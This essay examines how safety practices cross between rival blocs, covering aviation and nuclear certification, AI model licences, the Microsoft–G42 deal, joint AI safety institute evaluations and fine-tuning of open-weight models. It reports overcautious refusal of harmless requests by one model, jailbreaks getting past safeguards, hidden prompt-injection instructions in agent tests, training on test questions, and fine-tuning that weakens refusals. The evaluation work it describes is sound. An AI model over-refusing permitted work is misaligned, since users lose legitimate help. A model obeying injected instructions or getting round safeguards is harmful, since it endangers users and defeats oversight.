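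The method was a "shadow certification", which FAA (2018), a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, describes as mostly passive. American staff observe a foreign regulator applying its own rules so that the US can decide whether to rely on that regulator. For the ARJ21, they picked 53 of more than 300 tests at random, according to Wang (2015), *Jet closer to market-entry clearance*. For each test they looked at the guidelines, the equipment, the flight or experiment itself and the results. Luo Ronghuai, who ran the ARJ21 project, described the process in an interview with the World Economic Forum, *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015).

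One of the tests the FAA followed required the aircraft to fly in natural icing. Crews looked for suitable weather in Xinjiang, in north-west China, over four years but completed only part of the test, so COMAC took the aircraft to North America to finish it. Luo had expected certification to take at most four years after the first flight in 2008. It took six, and the paperwork came to 3,418 reports. The CAAC didn't waive the icing test, as a regulator eager to please a state manufacturer might have. But the FAA was watching the test, so nobody knows whether the CAAC would have waived it otherwise.

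The CAAC certified the aircraft on 30 December 2014. The shadow review ended soon afterwards without the endorsement China wanted. Govindasamy and Miller reported for Reuters in October 2015 that the two sides disagreed about why. People close to COMAC thought the FAA was stalling, partly for political and economic reasons, and said the CAAC found the Americans too rigid. The FAA said that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the review, and that COMAC planned a later version to meet American standards. The dispute was over unspecified "technical and bureaucratic issues", which makes it hard to tell a fair refusal from a protectionist one. That ambiguity weakens a veto, because a partner that thinks the motive is commercial has little reason to improve its safety.

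COMAC could also carry on without the Americans. It had nearly 350 orders, mainly from Chinese airlines and leasing firms, and some countries in Asia, Africa and South America accept Chinese certificates. Because of the refusal, it lost prestige and access to a market where it had expected to sell few aircraft.

Even so, China came out of the review with its first team of testing and certification staff, according to Luo. The team was still small. Luo put it at 50 to 60 people at the Shanghai certification centre and another 30 to 40 at the CAAC, compared with more than 250 working on flight-test certification at Boeing in Seattle. Huang recounts that after the review ended, the CAAC set up a working group on the problems the Americans had left open. The aircraft already had its Chinese certificate by then, which suggests that the CAAC was correcting faults in its procedures because it wanted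 to be good enough for the next aircraft.

The next plane was the C919, a larger jet that competes with the Boeing 737. The FAA insisted on finishing the ARJ21 review first, according to Aviation Week's *ARJ21 Delays Threaten C919 Schedule*. In 2017, the FAA gave up shadow reviews and agreed that either country could submit any type of aviation product for the other's approval. Huang calls this a real gain for China but argues that the Americans had only changed where they could block Chinese products. Under the new agreement, the first product in each category gets a "full technical validation", with no limit on what the importing country may examine. Later products get a narrower review of points the importing country has flagged as risky.

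The points the FAA flagged cover most of an airliner's design. *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) lists every American rule on an airliner's flight performance and handling, and all but five of the rules on its equipment. Unlike a plain refusal, the list shows the Chinese regulator, the CAAC, where the FAA doubts its work. Under the agreement, the FAA is supposed to examine Chinese projects less closely as the CAAC's performance gives it more confidence. Huang points out that this arrangement favours the US, whose approvals other countries already accept with little checking.

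When the South China Morning Post published *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe*, the ARJ21 had been flying for years without American or European approval. China certified the C919 in September 2022. According to Fortune (2024), COMAC renewed its application for European approval in November 2023 and asked for a decision by 2026. In 2025, however, the head of the European regulator said approval would take another three to six years. Foreign regulators can't stop COMAC's aircraft from flying in China, but they keep some influence over how the company designs and tests them as long as it wants to sell abroad.

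### The AP1000: a veto used for other things

At Loviisa the buyer was stricter than the seller, but the seller was stricter when China bought the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Several parties had the power to refuse. The US government could block the export, and China's regulator had to license the plants. Westinghouse could in principle have walked away, but it badly needed the sale because it had not managed to sell the reactor anywhere else.

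American influence over Chinese nuclear safety began much earlier. Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal*, a magazine for American diplomats, that the US started helping China build a civilian nuclear regulator almost from scratch in 1981. Chinese safety specialists trained at the US regulator, much as others studied safeguards at American laboratories, and took senior posts when they returned. So China's regulator reviewed the AP1000 using methods its staff had partly learned from Americans.

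The conditions Washington attached to nuclear trade were mainly about weapons. In 1996 it learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. It then demanded that China strengthen its nuclear export controls before American companies could do business there. China complied, and American experts advised on the regulations and trained people to enforce them. Three decades later, China still has those controls and uses the same system to threaten the US with limits on rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. A partner can keep a practice long after a joint project ends and use it in ways the stricter side never wanted.

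In 2006 the US government endorsed a deal that included transferring the technology for the AP1000 reactor to China. French, Russian and Canadian companies had also sold China reactors, which gave it strong bargaining power that it used to obtain know-how. China became the first country to build the AP1000, and its experience helped the American project at Vogtle in Georgia, whose two units were completed in 2024. China now operates more AP1000s than any other country and is building its own version, the CAP1000.

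In an emergency, the AP1000 cools its core for three days by gravity and natural circulation, without pumps or outside power, so anyone who copies the reactor faithfully also copies that protection. The design drawings don't include the habits of the people who build and run it. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) published a warning that China's mixture of French, Canadian, Russian and American reactor types was extremely dangerous for standardisation and operational safety. Each type needs its own training, spare parts and procedures, and a regulator has to understand every type.

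The US finally used its veto in 2018, when it sharply restricted nuclear exports to China over technology theft and possible military use. That ended several partnerships, including one to build an advanced reactor for TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded. The restrictions did not affect the AP1000s China already had, and they left the US with much less to withhold if it later wanted to press China on safety.

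### What China's safety record can show

Whether any of this made Chinese industry safer depends partly on how safe Chinese industry is, and two American observers disagree sharply about that.

Jeffrey Ding, whose theory of tacit knowledge came up in connection with weapon locks, began a project on China because its record in civil aviation and nuclear power surprised him. He told Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds his research, that the record was "remarkable" and that China often leads the world on safety measures in these fields. When the FAA tried to help India improve aviation safety, it pointed to China as a model.

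Ding gives an example of how a practice can change as it travels. The US improved aviation safety partly by protecting pilots and technicians who report mistakes. Chinese staff feared being punished for reporting, and from his early interviews Ding concludes that China solved this by punishing people more for failing to report. Both approaches produced reports, but by the definitions used here, the practice spread to China without the norm behind it, so it may depend more on someone continuing to enforce it.

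Christopher Ford, then the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation, took nearly the opposite view of the nuclear industry in a 2019 speech, *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*. He argued that Chinese officials had put expansion at home and abroad before safety, and that the industry had grown faster than regulators could handle. He said those regulators were more like construction managers than safety inspectors, much like American regulators before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. He also said that state companies saved time by hiring outside experts who did not always know a foreign technology well, instead of working with its developers. His most specific example is a Chinese institute that turned down a recommended training programme for a new reactor design, the Hualong One, which its parent company kept marketing to Pakistan and Argentina.

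Ford was defending export restrictions his government had just imposed, and one rejected training programme is weak evidence for an accusation against a whole industry. The Chinese government is no more neutral. In an account available from the USC US-China Institute, it says it regulates nuclear power by the strictest standards and has always put safety first.

The two Americans are also measuring different things. Ding looks mostly at results, while Ford looks at how the industry makes decisions. A clean nuclear record is weak evidence against Ford, because an industry can cut corners for years before anything goes wrong. A country that runs 50 reactors for ten years accumulates 500 reactor-years. If its practices were bad enough to cause a severe accident once in every 2,000 reactor-years, a rate well above what regulators accept, it would still have about a 78 per cent chance of avoiding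 one in that decade.

Aviation is more informative because Chinese airlines make millions of flights a year, so poor practice would show up sooner. China went 12 years without a major airline disaster until a crash in March 2022, after which the government ordered industry-wide safety inspections, China Daily reported. But as of 2019 most of the Chinese fleet was imported, about half of it American, according to Huang. Those aircraft had passed foreign certification before a Chinese airline bought them. The record is therefore good evidence that China can operate and maintain aircraft safely, but it provides little evidence about whether China's regulators would stop a Chinese design that wasn't ready.

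### BigScience: rules that volunteers agreed on

The most ambitious attempt to write safety rules for an international AI project came from the volunteers of BigScience, a research collaboration that ran from 2021 to 2022. Hugging Face was the main organiser, and more than a thousand people from dozens of countries took part. They built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that handles 46 human languages, and trained it on a French public supercomputer.

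The participants first agreed on an ethical charter that commits them to inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility, and they consulted it when deciding about data and release. A data governance group then worked out how people and institutions could keep some control over texts from their own countries, instead of handing everything to one central owner. The project only partly put this plan into practice, but it documented its sources and restricted access to some of the training data.

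The licence had the most legal force of the project's rules. Anyone could download BLOOM, but the licence forbade certain uses, such as spreading disinformation to harm others, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights. Anyone who trained a derived model had to pass the same restrictions on to its users.

Of the four steps, BigScience did the first carefully and had almost no means of doing the second and third. Before release, participants could object or leave, and the organisers could decline to publish. After release, the organisers were unlikely to notice a breach of the licence, let alone sue over it, as is the case with other open-weight licences.

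Yet the licence spread further than many enforceable rules. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, adapted it for their model. BigCode, a sister project that Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, used a similar licence for its StarCoder models in 2023 and also let programmers remove their code from the training data. This family of licences also reached China, where DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 closely follows the earlier wording, including the preamble, and lists forbidden uses.

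DeepSeek then dropped BigScience's use restrictions. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short, very permissive text with no limits on use. A developer that wants as many people as possible to build on its model has good reason to do this. Use restrictions are awkward for companies, which have to work out whether each product might break one, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, doesn't regard restricted licences as open source. Adopting BigScience's terms had been easy for DeepSeek, and nobody was in a position to object when it abandoned them for getting in the way of distribution.

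Wording can spread between blocs without any joint project because copying a well-drafted text saves lawyers time, but copied wording is also the easiest kind of practice to abandon.

### Microsoft and G42: conditions with governments behind them

Microsoft's agreement with G42 had far stronger backing. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, that runs data centres and develops its own models. American officials worried about its ties to Chinese suppliers, including the telecoms company Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an assurance agreement, which they had negotiated with the American and Emirati governments.

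Most of what outsiders know about the terms of Microsoft's agreement with G42 comes from the companies and press interviews. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and to protect the American technology it received. It also has to check who its customers are and what they do with Microsoft's services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that the company could impose financial penalties for violations and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it wouldn't have to rely on Emirati courts.

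The US government holds a second veto. Advanced AI chips need an export licence to go to the UAE, and Washington can grant the licences in batches. This makes a threat of refusal more believable than a single large payment would, because Washington can always withhold the next batch. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had received licences for tens of thousands of advanced chips for its Emirati data centres. Later that month the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

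These approvals are the clearest public sign of compliance, but they are indirect. They suggest that American officials were satisfied with G42's security, or satisfied enough given everything else they wanted from the UAE, which was promising large investments in the US at the time. They don't show what inspectors found, or whether G42 ever failed a check and had to fix something.

The agreement also deals mainly with who can reach the chips, the models and the data, which is a matter of security. It is much less clear that it changed how G42 tests its own models for dangerous abilities. G42 published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies had already promised to write one. Developers without any American investor made the same promise. The partnership may have helped, through Microsoft's experience or Smith's seat on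 the board, but G42 would probably have published something anyway.

### What gives a veto force

A threat to refuse a deal is effective when the party making it can do without the deal and the other party can't. While the Soviet reactors were being built at Loviisa, Finland was also buying two from Sweden's Asea-Atom, so Soviet engineers knew that their customer could buy elsewhere. COMAC had a huge home market, so American disapproval could embarrass it but not stop it. G42 depends on American chips for now. If Chinese suppliers could offer comparable ones, the conditions attached to the American chips would be harder to enforce.

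The party with the veto also has to know what to ask for. In *Leveling Up the Nuclear Trade Playing Field*, Levite and Dalton (2017) worried about countries buying their first reactor from Russia or China. These buyers have little experience of regulating nuclear power, and neither supplier could be relied on to insist on high standards. Russia had ruled out making even the existing standards a condition of supply. Levite and Dalton feared that other exporters would relax their own rules to compete.

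Yet Russia has shown it will work to demanding standards for a customer who insists on them. Rosatom signed a contract for another Finnish plant, Hanhikivi, in 2013. Seven years later it was still submitting basic design documents, which the Finnish owner would review before STUK did. The owner cancelled the contract in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and construction of the reactor never began. A newcomer without STUK's expertise might have approved the documents years earlier.

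Competent reviewers can do little without access to the work they are judging. The Finns could examine the welds, and FAA staff could follow a test from its guidelines to its results. If a partner in an AI project can only put questions to the finished model, it can count bad answers but can't see which data the developer filtered out, how many earlier versions failed, or whether someone trained the model on the test questions. To check those things, it needs the training records and evaluation logs, and probably some time with the engineers.

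Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, can order the Loviisa nuclear plant to shut down at any time in its life, but a veto over an AI model is effective only until someone hands over the weights. In a jointly owned laboratory, the voting rules would determine who could refuse before then. In a looser partnership, the stricter side has to write its veto into the contract at the start, while the other side still needs its money, chips or data.

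## Shared tests: how evaluation methods move between countries

A partner that can refuse to approve a model needs a way to measure its safety. If both partners use the same evaluation, they can at least argue about the same result. But an evaluation has several parts, and a country can adopt some without the others.

An evaluation starts with questions or tasks. Software gives them to the model and records what it does. People or a second AI model, called a judge, can then apply a grading rule that defines which answers count as unsafe. A threshold sets how many unsafe answers are too many. Finally, someone has to interpret the result. For example, they may need to work out whether the model failed a task because it was safe or because it was incompetent.

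A test's questions and software are files, so anyone can copy them in minutes, but graders in two countries can read the same rule differently. The threshold reflects how much risk a government or company will accept, so a country may want to choose its own. Interpreting the results depends largely on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down.

Suppose two institutes put the same 200 questions to a model with the same software and get the same 200 answers. The first institute grades 24 of them as unsafe, or 12%, and the second grades 40 as unsafe, or 20%. Both have promised to block any model that gives more than 15% unsafe answers, so the first approves the release and the second blocks it. They may disagree only about 16 answers in which the model warns that something is illegal and then explains part of how to do it. If the grading rule doesn't mention such answers, neither institute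 has broken it. With a limit of 25%, both would have approved the model, and they might not have noticed for years that they grade differently.

### The network and its pilot

Governments have compared their testing methods mainly through a network of AI safety institutes, which was founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute, UK AISI. China is not a member, so the network's work shows how tests move between countries that are mostly on good terms. Rival blocs would probably find it harder to share tests.

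The network has published three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each of two main strands |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud and data leaks; hacking skills |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
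| Who ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. On a test of school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but it scored 89.9% in Singapore, 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer from the text. A model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if the software cuts it off before it states the answer. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's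 score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US, and debugging couldn't close the gap. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get from the model. The American score is more useful for testing dangerous skills, where the bigger worry is usually what a persistent user could get.

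The institutes chose harmless tests that leading models had nearly mastered, because they wanted to study the testing process. Even so, they needed weekly meetings and access to each other's code to explain their results. Afterwards they discussed agreeing on methods before a test begins. They also wanted more help from native speakers, because the Americans had used English examples to test the model in 14 languages.

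### Grading answers in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The other members that took part were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from existing tests about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model break its rules. Singapore ran the models and sent out a grading guide. Australia repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, with slightly different computing set-ups.

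Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. However, the exercise was mainly about the grading, and the AI judge often disagreed with the human graders. They differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages.

Most often, the judge had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

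Human graders didn't always agree with the rule either. One model explained how to make a fake video of a public figure and added a warning. The guide used Singapore's rule unchanged, so Canada's Cantonese grader accepted the answer, but the grader thought the rule was wrong.

Canada also found that some questions depended on local law. Its graders judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't work as a copyright test because the poem's Canadian copyright expired in 2016. The Canadians strongly advised the network to consider local circumstances when choosing future questions.

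In Farsi, a flat refusal can seem rude, so the models often gave an explanation before refusing. The judge generally missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the response.

### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes that followed from the second exercise. The institutes used two judge models instead of one. They kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet so that the graders would not simply follow them. They also asked graders to record whether an agent's output made sense and whether its reasoning matched its actions, which helps distinguish a safe agent from a confused one.

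In the strand on fraud and data leaks, each agent attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the user's request was innocent but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data. The agents behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks with one model and 23% with the other.

The judges did worse than in the second exercise, although the tasks and models differed. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People failed the agent for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. People also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

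The Farsi results show that a score alone can mislead. When the user was innocent, hidden instructions hijacked the agents less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, since their tools also failed more often, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that received only the scores might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

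The UK led the hacking strand. British, EU and Australian teams gave two openly released models 119 puzzles from two public collections, ten times each. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's performance and hardly affected the other's.

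They also found faults in the test itself, such as missing files. A search of one of the two collections found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but a country that copied the test and looked only at the scores could have underestimated what the models could do.

For one of the collections, the teams used code written by the US institute, so American testing methods could spread even though the US did not take part in the exercise.

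### Who learns to run a test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Other members often translated, graded or wrote tasks.

Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, it graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would use. But the published reports credit Singapore with running those tasks, which were scored with Singapore's instruments. There is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three exercises.

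The same is true of Canada, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run models. Still, this division of labour limits what institutes can learn from joint testing. An institute that has only graded answers may know a lot about bad answers in its own language but be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out.

It also affects the quality of the test. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them had the least power to change the test.

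### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third. The network has since focused more on written guidance. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name.

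The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests and includes several practices that the joint exercises had shown were necessary. Evaluators should keep full logs, try a few questions before running the whole test, and check an AI judge against people on a sample of answers. They should also set aside perhaps 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. Otherwise they may keep adjusting their instructions until the model does well on the questions they are using, which is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

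The guidance does not cover interpreting results or trying to break a model's safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for most problems specific to agents. These omissions make agreement easier, because ten governments can accept the same advice on keeping logs without accepting the same level of risk. But two members could follow all of the guidance and still make opposite decisions about the same model.

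The document clearly shows American influence. It builds on a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) wrote that the members' early consensus reflected many of its own efforts, and that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The US missed the third exercise, but it may have influenced other countries' testing more by supplying a text for them to work from than it would have by taking part.

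UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published after a meeting in San Diego, reports that members agreed on clear objectives, repeatable methods and separate reports for each test. They had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

### Inspect and Moonshot

Two open-source tools have made it easier for institutes to run each other's tests. The British institute built Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, which has no connection with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Both send questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Both also include many public tests. Evaluators can change one component, such as the model or the grader, without rewriting the rest.

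The institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot in the pilot, partly to see how well the two would work together. Singapore then ran the language exercise on Moonshot and published the questions and metrics there. In the agents exercise, it used Moonshot again to test for fraud and leaks, while the hacking strand used Inspect's standard formats for things like messages and tool calls. An institute that adopts one of these tools accepts some decisions already made about how to organise a test, but it still has to decide which tests to run and what to do about a bad score.

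It is unclear whether Chinese developers use either tool when deciding whether to release a model. They could do so without joining the network or telling anyone. A mention of Inspect in a developer's technical report would be good evidence that the software had reached the company, but not that the company had adopted a British grading rule or would delay a launch over the result.

Foreign institutes can also test Chinese models without the developers' help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025. Publishing the results may put pressure on a developer, but the developer's engineers learn less from reading the results than from running the test themselves.

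### What the institutes should tell each other

Code for a maths test is easy to share, but it is harder to decide whether to share results for an unreleased model or a method for getting dangerous help out of one. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the rest of the network. They would first ask whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and then whether the information might belong to a company.

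| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute | Early safety and evaluation research | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed evaluation methods | Results of pre-release tests, before release |
| Evaluation software | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Access to unreleased models |
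| Definitions of an AI incident | Results of tests on released models, including tests done before release | Weights, private data and trade secrets |

Thurnherr sees good reasons to share evaluation methods. Common standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the most lenient country. Sharing would also build trust and help small institutes avoid repeating work.

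One reason to hold information back is that leaks become more likely as more people have access. Someone with detailed methods can learn how to draw out a model's dangerous ability, and a competitor who sees the results can learn which research looks promising. Institutes also depend on companies for access to unreleased models. A company may stop cooperating if it finds its secrets circulating among ten governments, especially where no law requires it to cooperate. Thurnherr leaves open the possibility of sharing some of the most sensitive material with a single trusted ally.

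These are sensible reasons, but another country's institute can influence a release only if it hears about a problem beforehand, which is when Thurnherr would hold the results back. Detailed methods are a problem too. In the pilot, the three institutes could explain their different maths scores only by opening their code and logs to each other. They could do that freely with school maths, but tests of weapons-related skills may themselves contain secrets.

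Canada's institute also favours openness with exceptions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in July 2026, recommends describing methods, uncertainty and limitations openly, while withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. Developers can spoil a test by training a model on its questions, because the model may then score well without having become safer.

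Thurnherr also warns against too little duplication. If every institute uses the same methods, they may all miss the same problem. The language exercise supports this, since separate human grading in each country exposed the judge's mistakes.

### Whether a shared test has changed a release

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely than the wider network has. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. They tested both models' skills in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. The American team found that, in most cases, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards it tested. It also found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison. The institutes published these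 findings without saying whether the models were safe to release.

The relationship continued after both institutes changed their names, and the network's 2026 guidance cites a paper they wrote together on analysing test logs. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of CAISI's report. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured some of its safeguards after the British team found a general way around them.

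By the companies' own accounts, testing by foreign governments has made some products safer. The accounts don't mention either company cancelling or postponing a release because of a shared test, though a company could have delayed one privately. The network's exercises were even less likely to affect a release, because they were about methods, and the first two used models whose weights were already public.

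*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that Britain's AI safety institute has said evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would let a network of institutes pause development when the risk is unacceptable. They also describe a disagreement over whether governments must have evidence of danger strong enough to justify intervening, or developers should have to show that their models are safe.

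That choice could matter more than how the institutes grade. In the earlier example, one institute found 12% unsafe answers and the other 20%. If the 200 questions are a random sample of what users might ask, the 95% margins of error run from about 7.5% to 16.5% for the first institute and from 14.5% to 25.5% for the second. Both ranges include the 15% limit. If the developer has to show that its model is below the limit, both institutes should block the release. If the government has to show that the model is above it, both should allow the release. Either way, they would make the same decision while still disagreeing about the 16 answers.

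## Building on another country's model: what safety behaviour is inherited

A developer can use another country's safety work without running a joint test, by further training an open-weight model from another bloc. This is probably the most common way to build across blocs, because it needs no partner and costs far less than starting from scratch. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, used 32 chips for under five days to teach a 30-billion-parameter model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA more about South-East Asian languages. It trained the model on 150 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a laboratory in Abu Dhabi used 22 trillion tokens, almost 150 times as many, to pretrain models of about the same size from scratch.

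A derived model starts with whatever the base model learned, whether the original developer helps with the project or never hears of it. Developers often publish two versions of a model, and the builder's choice between them affects what the derived model inherits. One version has only been pretrained, so it reflects any filtering of the training data but may not refuse requests reliably. The other has also been post-trained to refuse some requests, and the builder may preserve or damage that behaviour.

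### How further training changes refusals

A builder who wants to improve a model's maths can train it on thousands or millions of questions with worked answers. For each one, the training software calculates the probability the model gave each successive token of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. Nothing in the calculation protects the model's refusals. If none of the examples contains a harmful request, the model's maths can keep improving while its refusals get worse, and the builder won't notice without a separate test.

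Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned in 2023 that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a chosen set of examples) compromises its safety even when users don't intend it to. Both harmful examples and harmless ones from standard training sets weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations researchers have offered since.

Further training may weaken refusals because safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model usually continues as it begins, whether by declining or by helping. Ordinary training examples almost always begin by helping, so training on them changes the opening words on which a refusal depends. Another possible explanation is that refusals rely on a small share of the weights, which training for other purposes can disturb. Pretraining also uses far more data than safety training, and further training may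 pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. These explanations are compatible, and researchers were still working on the problem in September 2026, the month *When Safety Routing Breaks* appeared.

A small drop in a model's refusal rate can cause a large increase in dangerous answers. If a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests before further training and 90 afterwards, the number of dangerous answers rises fivefold, from 2 to 10.

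### K2 Think: from Alibaba's base to its own

The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think from the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, *K2-Think*, 2025). The team says it chose this version because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so it could see how much its own methods added.

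The developers trained the model on worked solutions in maths, code and science, along with some general chat. Then they gave it nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. They describe no training stage for safety.

Cheng and colleagues tested the model before its release on 23 public safety datasets, using 100 cases from each. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on one set of harmful questions and 0.97 on a test of toxic content. It did much worse on requests involving physical danger (0.49) or help with cyberattacks (0.47). Its average across four broad areas was 0.75. They published the weights and opened a public website anyway, and said that fixing the weaknesses was a priority.

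The model refused many harmful requests, although its builders report no training for that purpose. The refusals may have come from Qwen's pretraining text or from the worked solutions and chat answers, which another AI model had generated. Cheng and colleagues don't report the same tests for Qwen, so their results can't separate these sources or show whether the new training made the model more or less safe.

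MBZUAI then stopped using Alibaba's model.

| Model | Date | Starting point | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | 0.75, average of four areas |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | MBZUAI's own pretraining | 86.41% of 14,700 test answers |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | K2-V2 | 83% to 98.2%, depending on the area |
| K2-Horizon | September 2026 | MBZUAI's own pretraining | 0.901, average of 88 tasks |

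The tests changed from one model to the next, so the table doesn't measure steady progress. However, *K2-V2* (2025) reports that its model did better than K2 Think on the same tests. This time the team had trained the model for safety, using harmful questions from four public datasets and disguised versions of them, all paired with suitable answers.

The new model was often too cautious. It scored only 0.11 on a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

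MBZUAI built K2 Think V2 on this model and announced it jointly with the American chipmaker Cerebras and with G42, the company bound by the assurance agreement with Microsoft (MBZUAI, 2026). MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the new model "100% sovereign" and says the institute used only data it had curated. But the institute had used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write most of the answers in K2-V2's core fine-tuning data. The team had to delete passages in which GPT-OSS referred to itself as ChatGPT. (US agencies accuse Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs, but OpenAI had published GPT-OSS for others to use.) So although the weights were the UAE's own, much of the behaviour K2-V2 learned in fine-tuning came from an American model.

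A builder can delete the name ChatGPT with a simple text search, but it is much harder to find every answer that reflects OpenAI's view of what a model should refuse. K2-V2's excessive caution might have come from those answers or from the institute's own choice of safety questions.

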